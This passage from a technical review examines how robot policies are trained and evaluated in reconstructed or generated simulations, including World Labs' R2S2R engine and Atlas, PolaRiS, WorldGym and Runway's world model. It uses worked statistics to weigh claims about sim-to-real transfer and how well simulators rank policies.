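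In *EmbodiedSplat*, Chhablani and colleagues (2025) captured real indoor spaces with an iPhone, used Gaussian splatting to turn the captures into meshes, and loaded the meshes into the simulator Habitat. The robot's task was to reach the place shown in a photo. The researchers took policies already trained on large collections of other buildings, trained them further in the simulated copy of the target space, and then tested them on a robot in the real space. The extra training raised the real-world success rate by 20 percentage points for a policy first trained on scans of real buildings, and by 40 points for one first trained on artificial homes.

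The study also compared results in simulation with those in the real spaces and found correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Policies that did better in simulation tended to do better in reality, so a team could use the simulation to choose between them. The success rates could differ, however. A policy could succeed in 90% of simulated runs and 60% of real ones, and the correlation could still be high if every other policy's success rate fell by about as much.

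*Vid2Sim* (Xie and colleagues, 2025) simulated city streets from single-camera video. It combined splats for the robot's view with a mesh for collisions, so policies could learn by trial and error in a simulation that responded to their actions. Their success rates were 31.2% higher in the simulated streets and 68.3% higher in the real world than those of policies trained in earlier kinds of simulation.

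Both studies support the method more than Atlas itself, because they reconstructed scenes from recordings of the place without relying on a generative model to fill in large unseen areas from a couple of dozen frames. The *EmbodiedSplat* design would also work well for testing Atlas. A team could train one copy of a policy in an Atlas scene made from 24 frames and another in a scene made from a thorough scan of the same rooms, then count how often each copy reaches its goal on the real robot.

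## Building simulations of objects that robots handle

Simulating a robot that plugs in a cable takes more than the geometry and images that Atlas produces. Unlike a delivery robot, which can pass its test without touching anything, this robot is in contact with the cable almost the whole time. The result depends on how easily the cable bends, how much the plug weighs and how slippery the coating is, and photos don't show these properties directly.

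World Labs uses its R2S2R engine, which came from SceniX, to build simulations of objects that robots handle. The company's post *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (28 July 2026) describes how the engine turns recordings of a real task into a simulation, trains a policy there and moves the policy to a real robot. In one example, a YAM robot arm slides a cable, routes it and plugs it in.

### What a photo of a cable leaves out

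Take friction first. If each of two gripper fingers presses on the cable with force $N$, the grip can resist a pull of up to

$$F_{\max} = 2\mu N$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. With 3 newtons per finger and $\mu = 0.4$, the limit is 2.4 newtons. A cable with a glossier coating might have $\mu = 0.2$ and a limit of 1.2, so a 2-newton tug would pull it out of the gripper. The two cables could look the same in a photo. The robot also has to slide along the cable at some points and hold it firmly at others, so a simulation can be wrong in both directions.

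Stiffness matters just as much. Suppose 10 centimetres of cable stick out of the gripper. The free end droops under its own weight by roughly

$$d = \frac{wL^4}{8B}$$

where $w$ is the weight per metre, $L$ is the free length and $B$ is the cable's resistance to bending. A cable of about 50 grams per metre ($w = 0.5$ newtons per metre) with $B = 0.0005$ newton square metres droops by 1.25 centimetres. If the simulated cable is only half as stiff, it droops by 2.5 centimetres. A policy that learned to allow for the larger droop would hold the real plug more than a centimetre too high, unless it corrected itself by watching the plug.

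Other objects have other hidden properties. In World Labs' box-packing example, a two-armed ALOHA robot has to handle cardboard flaps, which fold along a crease and may spring back. A closed box could be empty or full of books, so its weight can't be judged from its appearance.

Even with all the right values, contact is hard to calculate. A physics engine advances the simulation in small time steps and checks for contact at each one. At 500 steps per second, a plug moving at half a metre per second travels a millimetre between checks, so it can already be inside the thin wall of a socket when the engine detects the contact. The engine then has to push the two apart, and if it pushes too hard, they fly off.

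*SimWeaver* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three simulators on a task in which two robot arms had to grasp and lift a garment. In Nvidia's Isaac Sim, the arms never got a stable grasp. In a second simulator, based on the Newton engine, they always grasped the garment, but then the cloth passed through solid objects in 77.5% of runs and "exploded" in the other 22.5%. In the researchers' own simulator, the arms succeeded every time. The researchers ran the other two at the officially recommended settings, so an expert might get better results from them. But all three simulators used the same garment mesh, so better geometry wouldn't have helped.

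### Learning how an object behaves from video

A person can tell how stiff a cable is by bending it. SceniX's founders, Yunzhu Li and Changxi Zheng of Columbia University, worked on a way to get the same information from video. Yunzhu Li, an assistant professor, discussed the purchase with Fei-Fei Li in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026).

Yunzhu Li was one of the researchers behind a method that Jiang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *PhysTwin*, applied to ropes, stuffed animals, cloth and packages. Three depth cameras film a person moving the object by hand. The software represents the object as many small masses with springs between them. The force on mass $i$ is

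$$F_i = \sum_j \left[ k_{ij}\bigl(\lVert x_j - x_i\rVert - l_{ij}\bigr)\frac{x_j - x_i}{\lVert x_j - x_i\rVert} - \gamma\,(v_i - v_j) \right] + F_i^{\text{ext}}$$

The first term is the pull of each spring, which has stiffness $k_{ij}$ and natural length $l_{ij}$. The second is damping, which stops the object from wobbling forever, and the last is gravity and collisions. If a spring with a natural length of 10 millimetres and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre stretches to 11 millimetres, it pulls with 0.1 newtons. This force accelerates a one-gram mass at 100 metres per second squared, so after a tenth of a millisecond the mass is moving one centimetre per second faster. The simulator repeats this calculation for every mass at every time step.

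The software finds the stiffness by moving the simulated object along the path of the filmed hand and comparing the result with the video. It first tries many values for a single stiffness shared by all the springs. Once one gives a reasonable match, it adjusts each of the springs separately, and there can be tens of thousands. Gaussian splats attached to the masses give the object its appearance.

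Video alone can't determine a cable's absolute mass or stiffness, much as a photo alone can't show whether a house is full-size or a doll's house. If you double every mass, every stiffness and the damping in the formula, all the forces double too, but the accelerations stay the same. The original and doubled cables would move identically on video, but the heavier one would push twice as hard against a socket. Weighing the cable would show which set of values is correct.

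*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) turned this method into a robot simulator. Yunzhu Li and Zheng were co-authors, and several of the team worked at SceniX. The simulated gripper holds objects by friction alone, whereas many simulators use the shortcut of attaching the object to the gripper. The fingers stop closing when the contact force reaches a set limit. The tasks included packing a plush sloth into a small box and threading a cotton rope through a clip.

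The researchers then removed parts of the simulator to see how much each one mattered. They ran the same policies in simulation and on a real arm and measured how closely the success rates correlated:

| Version of the simulator | Toy packing | Rope routing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.944 | 0.901 |
| One stiffness for all springs | 0.694 | 0.832 |
| No colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 |

Wrong stiffness did more harm in the toy task, but in the rope task it was worse to leave the phone scans' colours uncorrected, because the policies were trained on images from the robot's own cameras. Each test had only 20 or 27 starting positions, so small differences in the results don't mean much. Still, the simulation apparently needs both accurate physics and accurate images.

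### From a recorded task to a trained robot

The R2S2R engine combines this kind of reconstruction with policy training. For the cable task, going by the July post, it works like this:

1. The team records the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the cable and demonstrations of the task.
2. The engine reconstructs all of this as an interactive simulation.
3. The real and simulated robots replay the same sequence of actions, and the team compares what the cameras see, how the cable moves and how the attempt ends.
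4. The engine varies the position of the cable, the clutter, the lighting, the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting state and the physical properties.
5. A policy trains in these variations.
6. The policy moves to the real robot, and the results there help to improve the simulation.

World Labs has released few details about the second step. It wrote that the engine combines "different representations and modeling techniques according to what matters for each task". That could include the mass-and-spring method, which would suit a cable, but World Labs hasn't confirmed this. Hu and colleagues get the physical values another way, by looking up each fabric in a library of laboratory measurements.

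In the third step, the robot replays its actions in open loop, without reacting to what it sees. This makes the test strict, because a policy that reacted to the cable could compensate for a small error in the simulation. In open loop, the same error makes the real and simulated cables visibly drift apart.

A simulation can match the real robot and object on one sequence by coincidence. A simulated cable that is too stiff and too slippery might end up in the same place as the real one when the robot pulls slowly, but not when it pulls fast. Testing several different movements would be better. World Labs showed pairs of matching videos and claimed "a new bar for sim-real alignment", but gave no measurements, such as the distance between the real and simulated cable ends after each replay.

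The variations make the policy less dependent on exact values. If the simulated friction coefficient were always 0.4, the policy could learn to squeeze with 2.5 newtons per finger, just enough to resist a 2-newton pull. If the coefficient varied between 0.2 and 0.6, the policy would have to learn to squeeze with 5 newtons per finger or react when the cable slips. Genesis AI, which makes a rival simulator, has kept simulated data out of pretraining for now because of a related risk. Its *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* explains that better results in the simulator might only reflect "a tighter fit to the simulator dynamics".

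Another advantage of training in simulation is that the team has complete information about the scene. Measuring exactly where the cable touches the clip, and with how much force, is difficult on a real robot. The simulator provides these numbers at every step, and the team can also go back and see what would have happened if the robot had done something else.

### What Atlas contributes

World Labs wrote that Atlas "aids in building" such simulations. In a caption in the launch post, it also claimed that Atlas enables Real-to-Sim, "recreating physical interactions with rigid, articulated, and deformable objects". World Labs doesn't list friction or stiffness among the kinds of data for Atlas, so the caption may not mean that Atlas works out the physics itself.

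The July post never mentions Atlas by name. It describes the engine as a combination of environments "generated by world models" and "task-aligned robotic simulation", which suggests that a world model makes the surroundings while other software handles the task. But it also credits a new "generative world modeling system" with appearance, geometry and physics all together. An early version of Atlas may have been part of this system. World Labs hasn't said so, and its published statements support only the following division:

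| Part of the work | What World Labs has attributed to Atlas |
|---|---|
| Shape and look of the surroundings | Atlas reconstructs these as images, depth maps and splats |
| Images from the robot's cameras | Atlas generates these for navigation; World Labs didn't specify for handling objects |
| New objects, lighting and backgrounds | Atlas supports such variations, but World Labs didn't specify how |
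| Mass, friction, joints and stiffness | No specific role |
| Calculating contact and motion | No specific role |
| Replaying actions to check the simulation | No specific role |
| Training the policies | No specific role |

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps of a similar system from Nvidia and several universities, which helps show where Atlas could fit. The system estimates a depth map from a video, cuts out each object and generates a mesh for it. Separate software finds moving parts, such as drawers, and works out their joints. A vision-language model (a chatbot-like model that can also interpret images) then assigns each object a mass and a friction value. Finally, a physics engine separates any objects that overlap. The background can be a set of Gaussian splats.

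Atlas could plausibly do the depth and background steps from fewer pictures than usual. It would be less useful for the plug and socket, because its error of about 5 millimetres on close-up objects is too large for a plug that has to fit with a millimetre to spare. Someone building the cable simulation would probably scan or measure those two parts separately and use Atlas for the room around them.

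The variations World Labs promised at the Atlas launch are narrower than those in the July post. World Labs listed the objects, their positions, the robot's motion, the lighting and the background, but not the physical properties. The public tools on its home page include nothing for setting masses or joints or for training a policy, so a robotics team that signs up for Atlas today would need other tools for those tasks.

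Some press coverage blurred this distinction. The day after the launch, 虎嗅网's *李飞飞World Labs发布Atlas* (2026) listed the box-packing, cable and test-tube results among the reasons Atlas is valuable for robot training, but World Labs had published them five weeks before the launch as results of the R2S2R engine. The article also said that Atlas has built-in physical constraints, which would reduce the need for rarely recorded data such as friction coefficients, but World Labs didn't claim this at the launch.

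### An hour without help

World Labs reported that policies trained in the engine with "zero real-world training data" worked on several kinds of real robot. Five tasks each ran for an hour without human intervention. An RB-Y1 robot routed a power cord around a refrigerator with two arms, the YAM robot handled and unplugged the cables, and a Flexiv arm moved test tubes. An xArm picked single markers out of a pile in one run and single pencils in another. The box-packing policy also worked on the real ALOHA robot, even when the lighting changed, but World Labs didn't report a one-hour run for it.

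"Zero" refers to the data that trained the policies. The engine still needs real recordings to build the simulation, including demonstrations of the task. World Labs didn't specify whether the demonstrations also guided the training, for example as starting points for simulated ones. World Labs describes training with "minimal" real-world data, instead of none, near the end of the same post.

An hour without a failure also says less about reliability than it seems to. Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

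$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

World Labs didn't publish the number of attempts. If each took 30 seconds, an hour would contain 120, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/120, or 2.5%. At that rate the robot would fail about 24 times in an eight-hour shift. Routing a cord around a refrigerator probably takes longer than 30 seconds. If each attempt took two minutes, an hour would contain 30, and the bound would rise to about 10%.

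This calculation assumes that World Labs didn't pick the best of several runs. If the true failure rate were 1%, about 30% of hour-long runs of 120 attempts would have no failures. A team that filmed three such runs would have a 66% chance of recording at least one with no failures. World Labs didn't report how many runs it recorded.

World Labs also didn't define failure when it wrote in the post that the policies ran "without failure". The captions use the phrase "without intervention", which could cover a run where the robot drops a pencil and picks it up again. A factory might tolerate a dropped pencil but not a dropped test tube.

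For comparison, the silk-grasping policy of Hu and colleagues succeeded in 23 of 23 consecutive attempts on real robots. The same rule gives an upper bound of 13% on its failure rate, which is higher than 2.5%, but this bound doesn't depend on a guess because the number of attempts is public. The runs at World Labs may well be stronger evidence of reliability, since an hour is a long time for a robot to handle cables without getting stuck. Comparing the two properly would require a count of World Labs' attempts and dropped objects.

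### Whether it was the first

World Labs claimed that, "for the first time", policies trained entirely in simulation transferred directly across diverse robots and tasks, while tests in simulation predicted how policies would compare on real hardware and where they would fail. The evidence for these predictions comes mainly from a task in which an ALOHA robot passes a cube from one hand to the other.

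Researchers had already transferred robot policies from simulation to real robots before July 2026. In January, *Point Bridge* (2026) reported such transfer on a Franka robot arm, with 1,410 real-world trials across all its experiments. In March, *MolmoB0T* (2026) reported policies trained without any real robot data, using 1.7 million simulated demonstrations with random changes to friction, lighting and camera positions. The main policy succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real pick-and-place attempts, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, a well-known policy trained on real robot data. A related policy on a second robot, the RB-Y1, opened a real door in only two of nine attempts, though hardware faults contributed.

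Those were mostly rigid objects, and cables are harder. But in June, Hu and colleagues reported an average success rate of 91% on five tasks with T-shirts, silk and plastic bags, after training on 200 simulated demonstrations per task. They started from π0.5, so their policy had already learned from real robots, though not on these tasks. Simulating the physics was not enough, because real-world success fell to zero on all five tasks when they left out random colour changes that imitated their cameras' faults. *SILO* (2026), from early July, addressed sim-to-real transfer for multi-stage cable routing.

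Simulation doesn't always work this well. A policy in *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026), also from June, averaged 35% on a real robot after about 800 simulated demonstrations per task. So not every team could have matched World Labs' results by then, but other teams had already shown direct transfer on several robots and with soft objects.

Even if World Labs' claim was about the combination of training and testing, others had combined them before. Ranawaka and colleagues trained policies in simulation that worked on two real robot setups, reaching 99% on one task and 100% on another. They also ran five kinds of policy on seven tasks, both in simulation and on real robots, and the success rates in the two settings had an average correlation of 0.911. Their paper, which Fei-Fei Li co-authored, appeared in June, a month before the World Labs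 post, and names three earlier systems that had done both.

The founders' earlier work doesn't contradict the claim in the same way. Zhang and colleagues showed that a simulation can predict how well robot policies handle ropes and soft toys, but they trained those policies only on real data. The R2S2R engine added training in simulation.

A narrower version of the claim may be true. *SimFoundry* assumes that objects are on a tabletop, and its tasks don't include cables. World Labs showed one engine that handled rigid, jointed and soft objects on five kinds of robot, and in its cube test it also compared where on the table the policies failed. No earlier system discussed here covers all of that. However, World Labs published no success rates for the tasks it trained in simulation, so its cable policy can't be compared with the cloth policies of Hu and colleagues.

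Training mainly in simulation may not be the best choice for a team that can collect some real data. Ranawaka and colleagues raised real-world success at storing a marker from 60% to 92% by training on simulated and real data together. Simulated data is attractive mainly because a team can make so much of it. In *Zero-HLM* (October 2026), a paper on humanoid robots that walk and handle objects, 100 simulated demonstrations per task gave an average success rate of 43.3%, slightly below the 46.7% from 100 real ones. With 800 simulated demonstrations, the average rose to 66.7%.

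## Testing robot policies in simulation before using hardware

Suppose a team has trained 20 versions of a cable-routing policy and wants to pick one for its robots. Testing each version 100 times on a real arm, at two minutes per attempt, would take about 67 hours, and somebody would have to put the cable back after each attempt. A simulator can run the attempts in parallel and reset the cable automatically.

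World Labs wrote in its July post on the R2S2R engine that a useful simulation "need not match real-world success rates exactly", as long as it leads to the same decisions as real tests. It has to rank policies correctly, and the policies have to fail in the same situations as on the real robot. Improvements in simulation should also carry over to hardware.

World Labs tested the R2S2R engine against this standard, and other groups have tested similar systems. No one has said that any of these tests used Atlas, and no study of policy testing in Atlas appears to have come out by early December 2026.

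### Measuring agreement with reality

Take four policies that a team has tested both on a robot and in a simulator:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real rank | Simulated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 70% | 65% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 50% | 35% | 3 | 3 |
| D | 30% | 10% | 4 | 4 |

The simulator underrates all four policies and puts A and B the wrong way round. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree:

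$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between a policy's two ranks and $n$ is the number of policies. The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. The value of $\rho$ ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. If the simulator had swapped A and D instead, $\rho$ would be −0.8, and the team would have picked its worst policy.

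Many robotics studies report the Pearson correlation, $r$, which uses the success rates themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line. In this example, $r$ is 0.96. A simulator that underestimated every policy's success rate by exactly 20 percentage points would have an $r$ of 1.

Neither number measures how much worse a wrongly chosen policy would perform on the real robot, so researchers also use the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, they find the largest gap in real-world performance between it and any policy that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then average these gaps. A and B each have a gap of 10 points, while C and D have none, so the MMRV is 5 points, or 0.05.

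All three measures can look good by luck when there are only a few policies. A simulator that ordered four policies at random would get the order exactly right one time in 24. With eight policies, the chance falls to one in 40,320.

### The cube-handover study

To test the ALOHA robot passing a cube between its hands, World Labs ran each policy checkpoint 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on the real robot. In each setting, half of the trials started with the cube inside the region covered in training, and half with it outside. The policies responded to visual input during the trials, unlike the open-loop replays that World Labs uses to check its simulations.

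According to World Labs, policies that did better in simulation also did better on hardware, inside and outside the training region and across different policy designs. The simulation also showed when a policy was improving during training and when it had levelled off, and failures occurred in similar parts of the table in simulation and on hardware.

World Labs also showed matching videos of a near miss in simulation and reality. The policy normally grips the cube near its centre, but at the limit of its abilities it grips close to the edge and almost fails. It did this in both videos and still completed the task. Another pair of videos shows matching failures. Matching behaviour is a stricter standard than matching success rates, because a policy could succeed 70% of the time in both settings but fail for different reasons. However, World Labs didn't report how often the simulated and real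 outcomes matched when the cube started in the same place.

The company presented the results as charts. The post's text doesn't include a correlation coefficient or the number of checkpoints, so the results are hard to compare with those of other systems.

World Labs also didn't say whether the cube policies were trained in the same simulation used to test them. If they were, they might have learned to rely on its quirks, which could raise their simulated scores. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their earlier work on ropes and soft toys by training every policy on real demonstrations.

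### How much 50 real trials can settle

If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, the 95% margin of error after $n$ independent trials is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 80%, the 50 real trials in each half of the cube study give a margin of ±11 percentage points. The 1,000 simulated trials give ±2.5. When a team compares two policies, the uncertainty in both results counts. For two policies near 80%, the margin on the difference is

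$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.16$$

So telling two policies apart takes a measured gap of roughly 16 points on hardware, compared with 3.5 points in simulation. Even if the true gap were 16 points, the measured gap would reach that threshold only about half the time, because chance can make it smaller.

World Labs reports that the simulation "preserves policy rankings". This is convincing for policies whose success rates are far apart, but it can't mean much for close ones, because hardware tests can rank those wrongly. For example, if two policies have true success rates of 80% and 75% on hardware, the weaker one will come out ahead in about a quarter of hardware tests with 50 trials per policy. In those cases, even a perfect simulator would seem to have ranked the pair wrongly.

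The same problem affects the finding about where policies fail. If you divide the training region into 25 squares, each square gets 40 simulated trials but only two real ones. The real trials can show that a policy does poorly on the left side of the table, but not that it has a weak spot a few centimetres wide.

Noise in the real trials also limits the correlation that a study can measure. If the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the noise in the real results has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon$, a perfect simulator would typically score about

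$$r \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon^2}}$$

With 50 trials per policy and an 80% success rate, the standard error $\varepsilon$ is 5.7 percentage points. If the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, a perfect simulator's correlation with the hardware results is 0.87. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the correlation is 0.98. A team can therefore raise its correlation by including a few very weak policies, so it is risky to compare correlations from studies that tested different policies.

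More simulated trials reduce only the random error in the simulated score. If the simulated cube is easier to grip than the real one, even a million trials will give the wrong success rate for the real robot.

### PolaRiS: scanned scenes with a physics engine

*POLARIS*, by Jain, Zhang and colleagues, describes a system similar in approach to the R2S2R engine but gives much more detail. Someone films a room for two to five minutes, with a printed pattern in view to set the scale. Software turns the video into flat Gaussian splats for rendering images and a mesh for simulating contacts. A generative model makes the movable objects from photos, and the physics engine in Isaac Sim calculates the motion. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

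The researchers built simulated copies of six real scenes and tested five general-purpose policies that follow written instructions on a Franka arm. They ran each policy 20 times in each real scene, for a total of 600 real runs, and 50 times in each simulated copy. They gave points for reaching, lifting and placing the objects rather than counting only complete successes. The Pearson correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.83 across the scenes.

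The PolaRiS scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with results from RoboArena, a benchmark in which several laboratories test policies on real robots. One of the five policies had no RoboArena results, so the correlation is based on only four.

The researchers got these results only after training each policy a little further on a mixture that included about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. The original policies gave correlations too low for accurate ranking, mainly because the simulated images differed slightly from real ones. The extra training improved the ranking, but too much of it made the ranking worse again. It also meant that the policy in the simulator was an altered copy of the one on the real robot, so a team would have to make such a copy of every checkpoint it wanted to screen.

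PolaRiS predicts rankings more reliably than absolute scores. One policy, based on the vision-language model PaliGemma, did worse in simulation, relative to the others, than it should have. All the tasks used rigid objects, so the results don't show whether the method would work for a cable. The physics didn't have to be exact for these tasks. When the researchers randomly changed friction and mass by up to 20%, the scores fell but the correlation stayed at 0.76 or above.

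The comparison with LIBERO, a popular hand-built simulation benchmark, shows why realistic scenes are worth the effort. After training on LIBERO's own data, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on it, even though they ranged from weak to strong on real robots. Those scores are too close together to help a team choose a policy.

### RobotArena ∞: scenes translated from old videos

PolaRiS still requires someone to film each room, whereas *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from videos already in robot datasets. Google's Gemini picks out the objects in a frame and estimates their physical properties, and another model turns each object into a mesh. Software then works out the camera's position and fills in the background behind the robot and objects.

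This automation let the researchers test four policies in a hundred environments and hundreds of altered versions. Crowdworkers watched pairs of simulated attempts and chose the better one, more than 7,000 times in all. A statistical model turned these choices into a ranking by giving each policy a strength $\theta$, so that policy $i$ beats policy $j$ with probability

$$\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}$$

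A policy with twice the strength of another should win two out of three comparisons. The crowdworkers' ranking agreed with automatic scores from Gemini.

But both rankings are based on the simulated videos. If the simulated carrot is too slippery, the people and Gemini can agree perfectly about which policy handles it better and both be wrong about the real carrot. The researchers compared simulation with reality on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate, with three of the policies. Two succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. That result is encouraging, but it is far too little evidence to validate a hundred environments.

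The lack of real-world tests also makes one of the main findings harder to interpret. Policies did much worse in scenes from datasets they hadn't trained on. The researchers attribute this to poor generalisation, which is probably part of the explanation, but the conversion may also have worked less well on those datasets.

The system doesn't support wrist cameras, which many newer policies use. Jangir and colleagues also acknowledge that current simulators struggle with fine contact, such as pushing a charger into a socket, which is close to the cable task that World Labs demonstrated.

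### Generated video as the simulator

A video model can replace the physics engine altogether. The policy receives a starting image and outputs an action, the model generates the next frames, and the policy uses those to choose its next action. Nobody has to build a mesh or estimate friction, but the model must have learned in training what happens when a gripper closes on a cup.

WorldGym is an early system of this kind. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested its first version in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* by comparing generated results with those from the LIBERO simulator, which served as ground truth. They first used a policy whose behaviour was in the model's training data, then added random noise to its actions to make them unfamiliar to the model. GPT-4o judged whether each generated attempt had succeeded.

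| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in generated video |
|---|---|---|
| Original, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| Original, object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| Original, goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| Original, long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| Low noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| Medium noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| High noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

The model underestimated the original policy's success rate and overestimated those of the noisy versions. Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that it correctly ranked the four groups of tasks and the three noise levels. But it ranked the low-noise version above the original policy. Averaged over its four groups of tasks, the original policy succeeded 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the generated video. The low-noise version succeeded only 9% of the time in LIBERO but 50% in the video, so a team that trusted the model would have chosen the worse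 policy. The 50% has a standard error of 15 points, so the two policies may actually be tied in the model, but even a tie would be a serious error.

The model also made an orange disappear and turned one object into another. The researchers suspect that their training videos contain far more frames of moving arms than of arms touching things.

The final version did better on real-robot comparisons. *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that success rates in the model correlate highly with real ones, but that realistic object interaction remains difficult. Paper Notes' summary, also titled *WorldGym*, gives a correlation of 0.78 across individual tasks. It lists real success rates of 70.6%, 20.0% and 18.5% for three policies, against 67.4%, 23.8% and 15.5% in the model. The model clearly identified the best policy and put the other two in the right order, but the real success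 rates of those two differ by only 1.5 points, which is well within the margin of error for 170 trials each.

Runway, a company that makes video models, reported stronger results in February 2026. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Leavitt et al., 2026) tested eight policies on tasks from RoboArena, using only starting images. The company's model generated 1,450 rollouts, and about ten people rated the robot's progress in each. The correlation with the real scores was 0.95 and the MMRV was 0.033. The resulting ranking placed the best and worst policies correctly but had small errors in the order of the other six.

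Runway described the worst ranking error between any two policies as "negligibly small", but MMRV is an average over policies, so it can be small even when one error is much larger. With eight policies, an MMRV of 0.033 means the individual gaps add up to 0.26. If all of that came from one swapped pair, the two policies would be 13 points apart. The errors were probably spread more evenly, but we can't tell from the average.

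Runway also claimed to outperform PolaRiS, with a correlation of 0.986 against 0.98 on the types of policy that both had tested. Since the PolaRiS figure comes from four policies, this difference is meaningless. A more important advantage is that Runway's method doesn't need a scan of the room. However, the study covers only one robot arm at a table, and Runway doesn't try to predict absolute success rates.

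Another video system matched the RoboArena ranking even more closely. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 for eight policies, after 4,188 rollouts. An open video model called Ctrl-World did worse when Jain and colleagues tried it on their own scenes. It often hallucinated what happened when the gripper touched an object, and its MMRV was 0.23.

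### Right scores, wrong failures

A simulation that ranks policies correctly may still show unrealistic failures. In the October 2026 study *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested how well seven video models reproduce how, when and under what conditions policies fail. They used the simulator RoboTwin as the reference for most tests and ran it twice to see how much the results varied by chance. The success rates from the two runs had a correlation of 0.942. The highest correlation for a video model was 0.597, and two models had negative correlations.

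These correlations are much lower than Runway's, but the tests were also different. *WorldFailBench* calculated a correlation for each task separately, across five policies, and averaged the results. Runway averaged each policy's scores over many tasks first, which lets errors on individual tasks cancel out. A team that wants to know which policy is better overall may prefer Runway's measure, but a team with one particular job for its robot needs the per-task measure.

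In one task, a policy had to arrange blocks by size. In 66% of all reference attempts, it failed while grasping the small block. One video model showed this failure in only 6% of attempts and showed most failures happening while the policy placed the block. Developers who relied on that model would have worked on placing when the policy's main problem was grasping.

The models also underestimated how quickly a policy can go from success to failure. When the researchers turned a bottle another 20 degrees, one policy's success rate in the reference simulator fell from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of conditions, the models understated the change in 95.2% of comparisons.

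World Labs says the R2S2R engine reproduces this kind of boundary in the cube task. The engine wasn't among the seven systems, and nobody has published the same test for it. World Labs could run that test by moving the cube a centimetre at a time across the point where the policy starts to fail, with enough real trials at each position to measure the drop in success rate.

### When a simulator flatters a policy

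The main danger is that a simulator raises some policies' success rates more than others'. If a simulated gripper sticks slightly to whatever it touches, a policy that already grips the cube firmly gains little, but one that barely grips it now succeeds almost every time and may rank first.

Choosing the checkpoint that scores highest in simulation makes the problem worse. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good in reality, and each one's simulated score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-scoring checkpoint will, on average, look about 9 points better than it is. Running more simulated trials doesn't help, because the simulator's error for a given checkpoint is the same every time.

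A small flaw in a simulator can become a large problem when a policy trains in it. A policy that learns by trial and error will repeat whatever earns a reward, including a trick that works only because a simulated cube can pass through the edge of a table. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model.

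Several checks reduce these risks:

- Test policies that should fail. WorldGym's noisy policies exposed a weakness that its tests of a good policy couldn't have shown. A simulator that gives a broken policy 50% isn't ready to choose between good ones.
- Keep training and testing apart. A second physics engine, or at least different scenes, makes it less likely that a policy will score well by exploiting one simulator's errors.
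- Vary the physics. If the best policy falls to fourth place when friction changes by 10%, the team can't trust its lead unless it has measured the friction that precisely.
- Try some of the rejected policies on hardware. Testing only the winners can reveal that the simulator overrated a policy, but never that it discarded a better one.
- Watch the successes. A person can often spot a cube that jumps into the gripper, which a program that only checks the cube's final position would miss.

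Developers can also train a video model to depict failures more accurately. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline model tended to show a completed task after the robot had missed its grasp. Further training cut the average error in the predicted success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and almost eliminated the overall bias. These errors were measured against a conventional simulator, so they don't show how well the model would predict results on real robots.

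### Where Atlas could fit

Atlas could replace only the renderer in a simulator and would still need a separate physics engine, unlike WorldGym or Runway's model. Jain and colleagues found that differences in the images caused more trouble than differences in the physics, and they suggest diffusion-based rendering, which Atlas uses, as a possible improvement on splats. The survey describes a similar setup for self-driving cars, in which the OmniDreams model generates the sensor images while separate parts of a simulator handle traffic and physics.

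PolaRiS would be a good place to try this because its developers already have 600 real rollouts for comparison. They could keep the physics and policies the same, replace the splat images with Atlas's, and see whether the correlation rises above 0.83. If Atlas's images were realistic enough, the policies might also need less extra training on simulated demonstrations.

The wrist camera's view would be the hardest to simulate. The camera moves with the gripper and often shows little except the fingers and the object between them, which both change position at every step. Other software would probably have to draw the arm and the objects, as with people in a navigation test. Atlas would then draw the room behind them, which may be the least important part of the picture for a robot plugging in a cable.

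## What early users and the press reported

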